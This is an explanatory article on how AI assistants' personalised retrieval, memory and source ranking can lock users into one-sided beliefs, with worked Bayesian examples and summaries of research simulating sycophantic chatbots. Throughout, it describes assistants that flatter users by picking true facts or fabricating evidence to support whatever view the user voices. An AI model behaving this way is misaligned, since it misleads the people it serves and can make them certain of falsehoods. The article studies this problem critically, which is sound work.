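# Belief Lock-in from Personalised Retrieval and Selective Evidence in AI Assistants

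## What is belief lock-in, and how does an AI assistant choose its evidence?

Belief lock-in is a state in which someone holds a belief so confidently, or receives such one-sided evidence about it, that ordinary contrary evidence no longer changes the belief. People can reach this state without AI, and the concern about AI assistants is specifically how they select evidence. An assistant that searches the web looks through many pages and passes on a few, and its choice may depend on how the user phrased her question, what she told it last month or which publications she likes. She can then collect a lot of accurate evidence that all favours one side, with no easy way to notice. Work on the problem draws on probability theory, the psychology of belief, search engineering and an older argument about personalised media.

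### One user over six weeks

In an invented example, a user named Ines reads a post making the real but disputed claim that seed oils, such as sunflower and soybean oil, damage the heart. She asks an assistant whether seed oils are bad for the heart and gets an answer that leans towards no. Not quite satisfied, she clicks on a wellness newsletter among the links and subscribes. A week later she tells the assistant that she is cutting out seed oils and asks for recipes, and it stores that fact in its memory. An assistant's memory is the information about a user that it keeps and supplies to the model in later conversations.

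In week three, Ines asks what seed oils do to arteries. The answer draws on the newsletter, a podcast interview with a cardiologist who shares the newsletter's view, and a newspaper article about the dispute. All three sources are real, and the answer reports them correctly. In week six, a dietitian friend sends her a large review that found no harm. Ines asks the assistant what is wrong with the review, gets a couple of fair criticisms of its methods, and carries on as before.

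By then her belief looks locked in. In week three she probably received selective evidence, meaning evidence that someone or something picked partly because of which side it supports. Such evidence may all be true. A ranking that favours the newsletter is enough to produce it without anyone intending to, provided the newsletter favours one side.

Several older terms describe parts of belief lock-in. One is "filter bubble", which means a narrowed range of information produced by a system that adapts to the user. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, popularised the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, about search engines and social media feeds. Ines would be in a filter bubble if a stranger who typed her week-three question had got a noticeably wider set of sources. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens to real people.

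An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear mostly agreement and learn to distrust outside sources. The part about distrust comes mostly from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes voices that are missing from voices that people have learned to dismiss. Exposure to more sources helps when voices are missing but does little when people already distrust them. If Ines had never come across a review like the dietitian's, reading one should shift her view at least a little. But if the newsletter has convinced her that nutrition researchers work for the oil industry, the review may not change her mind, and she may even take it as further evidence of the industry's influence.

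Finally, confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. This bias is Ines's, not the software's, since she subscribed to the newsletter and asked what was wrong with the review but not what was right with it. In practice, her bias is hard to separate from the software's selection of sources, because a system that adapts to her clicks will select sources that reflect her bias.

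### What Bayes' rule takes for granted

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ines is 20 per cent confident that seed oils harm the heart, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then reads about a study that found harm. Small samples and messy data produce false alarms, so suppose a study picked at random would find harm 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so her confidence should rise to about 43 per cent.

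This would be correct if the study had reached her as a random draw, but the assistant selected it. She has observed that the assistant showed her a study that found harm, and the probability of that depends on how the assistant picks studies. Suppose ten independent studies exist and the assistant shows her one that found harm whenever there is one. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one of the ten found harm is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or almost 1. If the claim is false, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The likelihood ratio is now 1.12, so her confidence should rise from 20 per cent to about 22, an increase of about two percentage points instead of the twenty-three she made, even though the study is the same and its summary is just as accurate.

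Bayes' rule handles selected evidence correctly if the probabilities account for how the evidence was selected. Users of commercial assistants mostly do not know how it was selected, so they cannot account for the selection.

The odds form also makes the definition of lock-in more concrete. Someone at odds of 999 to 1 who meets contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third drops to 333 to 1, which is still 99.7 per cent. Most people are about that sure that smoking causes cancer, and they should be, but being this hard to move is a fault when the confidence came from counting hand-picked items as random draws. In terms of Nguyen's distinction, the odds are never multiplied for a missing voice, while for a distrusted voice they are multiplied by something close to 1. Ines thinks the dietitian's sources would deny the harm whether or not it was real, so their denial barely changes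 her odds.

### From the question to the cited sources

Assistants that search generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time*, trace this design to a question-answering competition that the Text REtrieval Conference ran from 1999 to 2007. Entrants' systems reworded the question, retrieved passages from a large collection, and then extracted, ranked and checked candidate answers. Language models have since replaced most of the hand-written rules. Information about the user can enter at every stage, though more easily at some than at others.

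Choosing evidence begins with query rewriting, the step in which an assistant turns a user's message into one or more search queries. Part of this step is repair because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a message can make sense inside a conversation and be useless outside it. If Ines types "and what about mayonnaise?", a search engine needs something like "seed oils in mayonnaise heart health". The assistant has to use the conversation to write that query, and the conversation contains her opinions. The other part is expansion, where the model sends several differently worded queries to catch documents that use other words for the same thing. Expansion can widen the results if one of the queries happens to target null findings, but it can also produce five versions of the same premise. Query rewriting matters a lot because no later step can bring back a document that no query reached.

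Retrieval then matches the queries against an index. Older methods compare words, while newer ones turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and use these to find documents close in meaning to the query. Zhao and colleagues describe retrieval as largely pluggable, meaning that developers can swap one method for another without changing the rest of the system. Personal information can enter this step through the query. A system can also use it directly, by filtering by location or searching the user's own email and files alongside the web.

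Retrieval usually returns a rough list that is longer than the model will read, so many systems sort it again with a more careful score, a step called reranking. Personalised source ranking, which means ordering or choosing sources partly by information about the user, fits naturally at this step. Ranking can also come to reflect a preference without an explicit term for it in the score. Zhao and colleagues report a move towards ranking methods that learn which passages most improve the final answer. If a developer measured improvement by how much people liked the answer, such a method might learn to favour agreeable passages.

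The model then writes the answer, and as it does so it selects from the surviving passages, the conversation and whatever the memory system supplied. It may rely on two passages out of eight and give a third half a sentence. No published score governs this choice, which makes it the hardest step to inspect. Agreement among the passages can also mislead. Some of the early systems that Zhao and colleagues review judged an answer by how often separately retrieved web snippets supported it. That test is sensible when the snippets are a fair sample, but if the earlier steps have skewed the sample, the snippets agree partly because of the skew.

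The assistant adds citations last. In November 2026, Google published a fairly detailed account of its own procedure for AI Overviews (the generated summaries above ordinary search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search). *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the main part. For AI Overviews, the system starts from the ranked search results, checks that they are relevant and gives snippets of them to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out", to cover different parts of the question. It writes the response from what it found, then links to pages that support it. Google adds that its systems choose which of those links to display by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources".

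That order of work limits what a reader can learn by checking citations. Ines can open every link and confirm that the page supports the sentence beside it, which is worth doing. But the links were chosen because they support the response, so she can learn little from them about pages that contradicted it and dropped out two steps earlier.

### A personalised score, worked through

The effect of reranking is easiest to see with numbers. Let each document have a relevance between 0 and 1, and let each user have an affinity for each source, also between 0 and 1, which the system estimates from clicks, subscriptions or stated preferences. A simple personalised score is then

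score = relevance + *w* × affinity

where the weight *w* sets how much the user's taste counts. At *w* = 0 everybody gets the same order. Here are five invented documents for Ines's week-three question, with *w* at 0.3.

| Document | Says seed oils harm the heart? | Relevance | Ines's affinity | Score at *w* = 0.3 | Rank: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart charity's guidance | No | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 → 4 |
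| Journal review of trials | No | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 2 → 5 |
| Newspaper article on the dispute | Mixed | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 3 → 2 |
| Wellness newsletter | Yes | 0.74 | 0.9 | 1.01 | 4 → 1 |
| Podcast with a cardiologist | Yes | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 5 → 3 |

Suppose the model gets only the three top-ranked documents. Without personalisation, two of them deny the harm and one is mixed. With personalisation, two assert the harm and the third is the same mixed document. The answer Ines got in week three was based on this second set. Even a perfectly fair summary of it would lean towards saying the harm is real.

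The podcast outscores the charity's guidance by only 0.94 to 0.93, but because of the cut-off, that difference determines whether the guidance reaches the model at all. A weight of 0.1 would have left the original order unchanged. So a "slightly personalised" ranking could change nothing or remove a whole side of the question, depending on how close the scores are and where the cut-off falls.

The formula has no term for what a document concludes. The tilt arises because the sources Ines likes happen to agree with one another. If she had liked the heart charity, the same formula with the same weight would have ranked the guidance higher, and a reader who likes sources on both sides of a question would see almost no tilt. Personalised ranking therefore produces selective evidence only when the sources a reader prefers tend to take the same side. This is often the case for a contested health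 question, but not for a question about a pharmacy's opening hours.

### What the companies disclose

Outsiders cannot see what weights deployed products use, or whether they use any. They rely on the companies' own documentation, which explains some steps more clearly than others.

OpenAI is most explicit about query rewriting. According to its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send more specific ones after looking at the first results. If memory is on, it may use relevant saved memories to rewrite the question. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and the assistant searches for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

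Nobody would object to that search. But if the vegan asked whether a vegan diet suits small children, using the same memory to slant the query towards vegan sources would prejudge the answer. OpenAI's published examples cover only food and location, so they leave open whether a remembered opinion can count as "relevant" when the user asks whether that opinion is true.

Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A Sources panel may appear under a response to show which personal items contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor. Users can turn memory off, or start a temporary chat in unpersonalised mode. On search ranking, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT uses "multiple factors" meant to help people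 find relevant and reliable information. It does not disclose whether those factors include anything about the user.

Google has gone further in connecting personal data to answers. In January 2026 it let paying subscribers in the United States link Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, under the name Personal Intelligence. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes recommendations that take account of a person's hotel booking, the brands they prefer and where they shop. Google presents this change to the content of answers as the point of the feature. The connection is opt-in, and Google concedes that the system may link unrelated topics or misread the context. Two months later, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced wider access across AI Mode, the app for Google's assistant Gemini, and Gemini in the Chrome browser. Gemini can also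 draw on Search and YouTube activity and on preferences from earlier chats, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* product page. Anthropic's Claude and the search assistant Perplexity also have memory features.

Google's examples, like OpenAI's, are about coats, sneakers and family holidays. Some outside evidence shows that personal data reaches the output. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Preferred Sources, Pichai Addresses AI Overviews* reports a small test by the marketing firm iPullRank in which brands linked to a user's own data appeared more often once Personal Intelligence was on, with Gmail the strongest signal. This result may not carry over to disputed medical claims, and because the test examined only outputs, it cannot show which step of the process let the data in.

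Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people name the sites they want to see more of, which raises the question of whether their choices change an AI answer or only how its links are labelled. The feature began in 2025 in Top Stories, the box of news articles in Google's search results, and Google extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May 2026. In *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, Google promised to label links from people's chosen sites in AI responses so that they could spot them. In its documentation for site owners, Google says a chosen site is "more likely to appear" in Top Stories, whereas in AI Mode and AI Overviews its content "can be highlighted" with a badge.

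Taken at face value, that means the May version did not change which evidence was chosen. Li reported the same at the time in *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources*, writing that the badges appear when a chosen site happens to be in the response. Li also reported that Google was working on using the choices as a ranking signal across its AI features, so that chosen sites would appear more often. In the formula above, this would raise *w* from zero.

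A label doesn't change the text of the answer, but it may change which link a person opens, and so what she reads next. Google reports that people are twice as likely to click a link when it leads to a site they have chosen. The label may account for only part of that difference, since people presumably choose sites they were already inclined to click on. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, similarly says that people in early testing were "significantly more likely" to click links that Google labelled as belonging to their paid news subscriptions, but gives no number.

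At the feature's May launch, people had selected more than 345,000 different sources. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) reports that the count had passed 600,000 by 20 August, and announces a button that publishers can put on their own pages to collect these choices. Both figures count distinct sites that at least one person has picked, so they don't show how many people use the feature or how one-sided any person's list is.

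On 1 December 2026 Google merged Preferred Sources and the "follow" button in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, into a feature called Favorites. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that earlier choices carry over automatically. Someone who followed a publisher in Discover for its recipes, for example, now has a registered preference for that publisher that also applies when she asks AI Mode a health question.

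It is still unclear what "applies" means there. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as writing that the preference "will apply across Top Stories, AI features in Search, and Discover" and will make it easier to see more from favourite sites, including in AI search. Although "see more" suggests higher ranking, Google used nearly the same phrase in May to introduce a version that only added labels in AI answers. The screenshots that Keverenge describes also show a label, a blue tick and the word "Favorite" beside links in AI Mode. Google has not disclosed whether the product now includes the ranking signal it was working on in May, and a user who sees a ticked link cannot tell whether the site would have appeared if she had not chosen it as a favourite.

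## How can true but selected evidence make someone certain of a falsehood?

Someone who reads only true things and reasons about them correctly can still become certain of something false if she is wrong about how they were chosen. The hand-picked study in the earlier example left Ines about twenty percentage points more confident than she should have been. Over a long conversation, such errors can cancel out or accumulate, depending largely on whether the assistant selects evidence in response to what she says. Researchers have worked this out using hypothetical users who apply Bayes' rule perfectly, so carelessness and wishful thinking can't explain the result.

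### Evidence that follows the user's hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, as a sampling fault. A fair assistant would ignore the user's opinion and return an example of the world as it is, but the paper's sycophantic assistant returns an example of what the world would look like if the user's opinion were right. The user does not know this, so she updates her belief as if the assistant had chosen the example without regard to her opinion.

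Write p(h) for the probability she gives to a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the probability of a piece of data d if h is true. She tells the assistant one hypothesis, h\*, picking it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so that a view she holds with 20 per cent confidence comes up a fifth of the time. Over everything she might say, her chance of receiving d is

chance of d = sum over all h\* of p(d|h\*) × p(h\*)

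Bayes' rule then gives her new belief:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ [sum over all h′ of p(d|h′) × p(h′)]

The sum in square brackets is the chance of d again, written with a different letter. Her average belief after the exchange is the sum of each possible new belief times the chance of the data that leads to it. The two sums cancel, which leaves p(d|h) × p(h) added up over all possible data. The values of p(d|h) add up to 1, so the total is p(h), the belief she started with.

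Ines's case can be used to check this. She was 20 per cent confident that seed oils harm the heart. She voices that view a fifth of the time, and the assistant then draws a study from a world in which 60 per cent of studies find harm. Otherwise she voices the opposite view and gets a study from a world in which 20 per cent do. Her chance of seeing a study that found harm is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28 per cent. Such a study raises her confidence to 43 per cent, and a study that found none lowers it to 11 per cent. Weighted by their chances of 28 and 72 per cent, these average 20 per cent, regardless of what seed oils really do to the heart.

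Although the average stays at 20 per cent, Ines's own confidence cannot settle in the middle. Every new study is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, so it moves her, and in the long run she ends up close to 0 or close to 100 per cent. If a hundred copies of her each talked to such an assistant, about twenty would have to end up certain that seed oils are harmful, and the other eighty certain that they are not, for their average to stay at 20. Her chance of becoming certain of a hypothesis therefore equals the probability she gave it at the start.

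The assistant voices a new hypothesis each round, drawn at random from Ines's current beliefs, but every possible conversation is exactly as likely as if it had drawn one hypothesis at the start and kept to it. It is as if the assistant had picked an imaginary world at random, using Ines's initial beliefs as the probabilities, and then reported accurately from that world for as long as she kept asking, so that she gradually learns which world it picked.

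A fair assistant leads her to the truth. Batista and Griffiths take the logarithm of her belief, which turns the repeated multiplication into addition, so each piece of data d adds log p(d|h) to the score of hypothesis h. Over many fair draws, the hypothesis that best predicts the real data gets the highest score, and this is the true one if it is on her list. Because she reasons the same way with both assistants, she needs no confirmation bias to go wrong with the sycophantic one. Their experiment with 557 people broadly agreed with the prediction.

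The derivation assumes that the assistant can supply any example the user's hypothesis calls for, whether or not such a study exists. This fits search assistants badly, because they have to find a real document. They could nearly always do so on a disputed question with plenty of studies on each side, and every item would then be true, but they might fail when the literature is small or lopsided. Testing how much this matters would require a model in which the assistant must choose from a limited stock of true facts.

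### A model with fabricating and factual assistants

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model meant to explain reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. Nothing in the model is specific to outlandish beliefs. It has one question with a true answer and a false answer, and a user who initially gives each a 50 per cent probability. Each round of conversation has four steps.

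1. The user voices one of the two views, drawn at random according to her current confidence.
2. The assistant privately collects two facts. Each points to the truth with probability 0.6 and to the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The assistant reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the third step, the assistant is sycophantic in some rounds and picks whatever report will most raise her confidence in the view she has just voiced. In the other rounds, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds that are sycophantic. The assistant never aims to convince her of either answer, so any lasting conviction comes from the repeated exchange between them.

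Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with facts like daily headlines about vaccines. Suppose a user says she thinks vaccines are dangerous, on a day when a new study found no link with autism but one child had a severe reaction to a flu shot. A factual sycophant reports only true things but picks those that best support what the user just said, so it will mention the child. A fabricating assistant may do the same, or may claim the study found a link. The researchers compare the factual sycophant to a chatbot that retrieves documents and cites its sources but whose training still rewards user approval.

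There are also two kinds of user. A naive user assumes the assistant always picks at random and reports truthfully. An informed user knows both strategies but not the sycophancy rate. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about the rate and the question together.

For each combination, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. They counted the users who reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer at any point. They acknowledge that those numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but a stricter threshold or a better-informed starting belief lowered the rates of false certainty in every case without changing the pattern.

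| Assistant | User | How often users became 99% sure of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating | Naive | Almost never at rate 0; significantly more often from rate 0.1; half of users at rate 1 |
| Factual | Naive | Less often than with fabrication, but significantly above the rate-0 level from 0.1, and rising |
| Fabricating | Informed | Far less often; significantly above the rate-0 level between 0.1 and 0.5, then falling |
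| Factual | Informed | Also rarely, but significantly above the rate-0 level from 0.2, and more often than with fabrication |

The figure of one half is expected because an assistant that always fabricates support gives no information about the world, so a user who starts at 50 per cent is equally likely to end up on either side. As a control, Chandra and colleagues tried an assistant that made things up at random, whatever the user had said. It also misled naive users, but less often at every rate above zero. This comparison separates the harm of agreeing with the user from the harm of inventing evidence. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) wrote his own version of the model and got similar results over 50 rounds. With a fabricating assistant at a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5 per cent of naive users became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

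It is harder to measure how sycophantic real assistants are. Chandra and colleagues use a rough estimate of 50 to 70 per cent, based on tests of leading models that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report that in these tests, which used medical and mathematical questions, the models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. Both figures describe how models respond when a user disagrees with them. An assistant that keeps its answer to a sum might still choose its sources to suit the user, or the reverse, so neither figure can be used directly as the rate in the model.

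### Two facts to choose from, and then ten

Suppose a user voices the false view in every round, and the factual sycophant always shows her a fact that supports it if it has one. It has one unless both of its facts point to the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. So she sees a fact for the false view 64 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of all facts favour it.

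A naive user multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each fact on the false side, and divides them by 1.5 for each fact on the true side. To get from even odds to 99 to 1, she needs twelve more facts for the falsehood than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86. The false side gains an average of 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28, facts per round, so she reaches those odds in about 43 rounds. If the assistant had picked its facts at random, she would instead have become 99 per cent sure of the truth in about 60 rounds.

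If the assistant can choose from ten facts each round, the probability that all ten point to the truth is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The assistant can therefore support the false view 99.4 per cent of the time, and the naive user is 99 per cent sure of it after about twelve rounds, even though the facts are as reliable as before. A bigger corpus normally makes a search tool better, but here it strengthens the selection, because a large collection nearly always contains a true fact that supports the false view.

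Users in the simulations are less stubborn than this one, because they voice each view with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. A user who is 50 per cent confident in the false view voices it half the time. She sees a fact supporting the falsehood in 64 per cent of those rounds and in 16 per cent of the rounds where she voices the true view. The overall share is 40 per cent, the same as a fair assistant would show her. With two facts a round, most of the facts she sees support the falsehood only once she is about 71 per cent confident in it. Below that point, even a factual assistant that is always sycophantic moves her towards the truth on average.

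Some users cross the tipping point by bad luck and do not come back. About 15 in 100 naive users who start at 50 per cent become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood before they become that sure of the truth. With a fair assistant, fewer than 1 in 100 do. If the assistant is sycophantic in less than about 42 per cent of rounds, there is no tipping point, and a user becomes certain of the falsehood only through an unlucky run of evidence, helped by the selection. A user who already leans strongly towards a falsehood is at much greater risk than one who starts undecided.

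### Knowing the rule

A user who knows exactly how the assistant selects facts can correct for the selection. Consider again the stubborn user, whose assistant is always a factual sycophant and chooses from two facts each round. If her view were right, each fact would support it with probability 0.6, and the assistant would find at least one supporting fact 84 per cent of the time. Because her view is wrong, it finds one 64 per cent of the time. The correct likelihood ratio for a supporting fact is therefore 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, whereas the naive user applies 1.5. She sees a contrary fact only when neither fact supports her view, which would happen 16 per cent of the time if she were right but happens 36 per cent of the time because she is wrong. A contrary fact should therefore shift her odds towards the truth by a factor of 2.25.

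Supporting facts are still more common, but the contrary ones now outweigh them. She becomes 99 per cent sure of the truth in roughly 40 rounds, compared with 60 when facts are picked at random. A fact that appears despite an attempt to avoid it carries extra information, which she can use.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random data with the best results from a larger batch, for an evaluator who knows she is seeing the best. Selection can help or hurt her, depending on how random error is distributed. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are rare, so the top result of a big batch is a fairly dependable guide to the true value, and a bigger batch makes it more so. If errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail, the top result depends more on one lucky draw, and a bigger batch makes the evaluator worse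 off.

The yes-or-no facts in this example help the knowing user when the assistant has two to choose from and hurt her when it has ten. With ten, a supporting fact is almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.006, because the assistant would find one almost regardless of the truth. A contrary fact has a ratio of about 58, but she sees one only about once in 165 rounds. She still learns the truth, but it takes her more than 300 rounds, while naive users reach the opposite conclusion in twelve.

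Real users do not know the rule exactly, and even modest doubt about it can leave them unable to tell whether their view is true. Suppose the stubborn user finds that 64 per cent of the facts she sees support her. She would see this share if her view were false and the assistant always sycophantic, but also if her view were true and the assistant sycophantic in one round out of six. She cannot tell these cases apart by counting more facts. With two facts a round, this ambiguity arises only if the assistant is sycophantic in more than five rounds out of six, but with ten it begins at about one round in three.

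Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analyse this as an identification problem. Two people watch the same endless series of signals but are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth. Both learn how often each signal appears, but the same frequency can fit more than one state of the world, so their conclusions depend partly on their starting opinions. The paper proves that, for every standard model of learning, some vanishingly small doubt about the signals is enough to keep the two people's opinions substantially different forever, provided the doubt leaves enough room for extreme possibilities. Ines and her dietitian friend could therefore read the same answers from the same assistant, both reason correctly, and still disagree.

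The stubborn user can escape by voicing the other view for a while. If the assistant is always sycophantic and the view she has just adopted is the true one, it will support her 84 per cent of the time. If her original view was right and the assistant is sycophantic only one round in six, it will support her only 44 per cent of the time. Users in the simulations make this comparison unintentionally, because they sometimes voice the view they think less likely. But they do so less often as they grow confident, which is about when they need the comparison most.

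This also helps explain the surprising result in the table that a factual assistant misleads informed users more often than a fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect, and the numbers support this. An assistant that fabricates support in every round agrees with the user every time, whichever view she expresses, and an informed user soon notices. She then discounts what it tells her and stays near 50 per cent, so she avoids the falsehood but learns nothing. The factual sycophant agrees with her 64 or 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 or 60 per cent for an honest assistant, and that difference takes much longer to notice. Its reports also carry some information, so she has good reason to keep listening.

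### The prosecutor and the judge

A perfect reasoner who knows she may be dealing with a sycophant can still end up certain of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a well-known result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt looks at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she always acquits.

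The prosecutor decides what to investigate and must by law report whatever he finds. His best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the result is "guilty", the judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent, and convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

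Here too the average belief equals the starting one, since 60 defendants at 50 per cent and 40 at zero average 30 per cent. But the judge's average is 30 per cent only across guilty and innocent defendants together. For the innocent alone it drops to about 21 per cent, so on average the evidence moves her towards the truth. The resemblance to Batista and Griffiths's derivation is therefore only partial, because their users' average belief stays the same even among cases where the hypothesis is false, as nothing they receive depends on the truth.

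The analogy is also imperfect because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor picks his investigation openly and cannot conceal the outcome, whereas a sycophantic assistant sees its facts first and then leaves some out. In a review, Kamenica (2019) says the results are the same if the prosecutor may withhold findings, as long as he cannot falsify them and everyone can see how much he set out to learn. The last condition fails for an assistant, because its users do not see how many documents it looked through.

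The judge's situation also shows how often informed users can become confident of a falsehood. Suppose users start at 50 per cent and correctly understand how the assistant behaves. Their confidence is then accurate on average, so 99 in 100 of those who reach 99 per cent confidence must be right. Even if everyone whose view is true reaches that level, at most about 1 in 99 of those whose view is false can do so. If users are unsure of the sycophancy rate, this limit applies to the average over all the rates they considered possible, so the figure for a particular rate can be somewhat higher.

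The simulations fit this. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that the vertical axis on the chart of results runs to 0.6 for naive users but only to 0.015 for informed ones. The vulnerability that Chandra and colleagues report in informed users is therefore a risk of around 1 per cent, part of which would arise by chance even with a fair assistant. They reply, reasonably, that small increases matter when a product has a billion users. In Konigsberg's version, which uses a fabricating assistant, fewer than 0.2 per cent of informed users became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at any sycophancy rate. He ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting and stopped at 50 rounds, too few to confirm or rule out an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point.

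For belief lock-in, the gap between naive and informed users matters much more than the risk that remains for informed users. The models are also least realistic about this gap, since hardly anyone knows the range of strategies an assistant might be using.

### Where the assumptions matter

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how robust real people can be. This assumption fits the informed user better than the naive one, who reasons perfectly but from a false premise. Someone who reasons badly but distrusts chatbots, or who forgets half of what she reads, would become certain more slowly than the naive user, or not at all.

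The model's question has only two answers, a limitation Konigsberg also notes in his own version. Beliefs about seed oils come in degrees and depend on other beliefs, such as how much someone trusts nutrition research. Batista and Griffiths's derivation shows that the basic mechanism works for any number of answers, but the figure of 43 rounds and the tipping point at 71 per cent depend on there being only two.

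The assumption that the facts are independent is shakier. Three newspaper articles about one trial are close to a single fact, and a reader who counts them as three multiplies her odds by 3.4 when she should multiply them by 1.5, which makes real life worse than the model. But overlap also gives the assistant fewer facts to choose from. If its ten facts are ten write-ups of two trials, the chance that at least one supports the false view falls from 99.4 per cent to 64 per cent.

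In the model, new facts also never run out, but real literatures are finite. An assistant that hid every contrary fact would still need twelve separate supporting facts to make a naive user 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. If 40 per cent of the facts on a question support the falsehood, the literature must contain about thirty facts to supply those twelve. If it contained only ten, four would support the falsehood, and the user would become about 84 per cent sure, unless she counted the same study again each time the assistant mentioned it. The danger is therefore greatest on questions with a large and noisy literature, like many in nutrition, and smaller where a few decisive studies exist.

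Finally, the simulated users hear only from the assistant. Suppose the stubborn naive user also gets one randomly chosen fact per round from another source, such as a doctor or a newspaper. If the assistant has two facts to choose from, she needs about 150 rounds to become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, instead of 43. It would take about 1.4 outside facts per round to cancel the selection completely, or about five if the assistant has ten facts to choose from. These figures assume that she gives outside facts full weight. If she has learned to distrust their sources, and lets each fact shift her odds by a factor of only 1.1, she needs about six per round to cancel the selection even when the assistant has only two facts to choose from.

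## Why do people fail to allow for the evidence they are not shown?

The gap between naive and informed users matters only if real people behave like the naive ones. In experiments many do, even when the experimenter has explained exactly how the evidence was selected. Economists call this selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one sees as if nothing were missing. One-sided evidence also goes uncorrected because people misread the contrary items that do reach them and discount items from sources they distrust.

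### Experiments with hidden numbers

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants in a Bonn laboratory to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the true average. Each participant saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those on the side they had guessed. If they had guessed above 100, it showed every remaining number above 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three of those. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

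In one round the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who guessed high after seeing the first 150 was then shown the next three numbers but not the 50 or the 90. The four numbers she saw average 130, but she could work out that the two missing ones must be below 100. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, so counting each missing number as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which is the true average in this round. Estimates averaged 109.8 in a control group that saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, and 119.4 in the group with the selective source.

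Enke scored neglect on a scale from 0 (the correct estimate) to 1 (the plain average of the visible numbers). Over eight rounds, the 74 participants with the selective source scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. About half of the participants answered consistently enough to reveal a method, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or did not correct at all, so few of them were in the middle of the scale.

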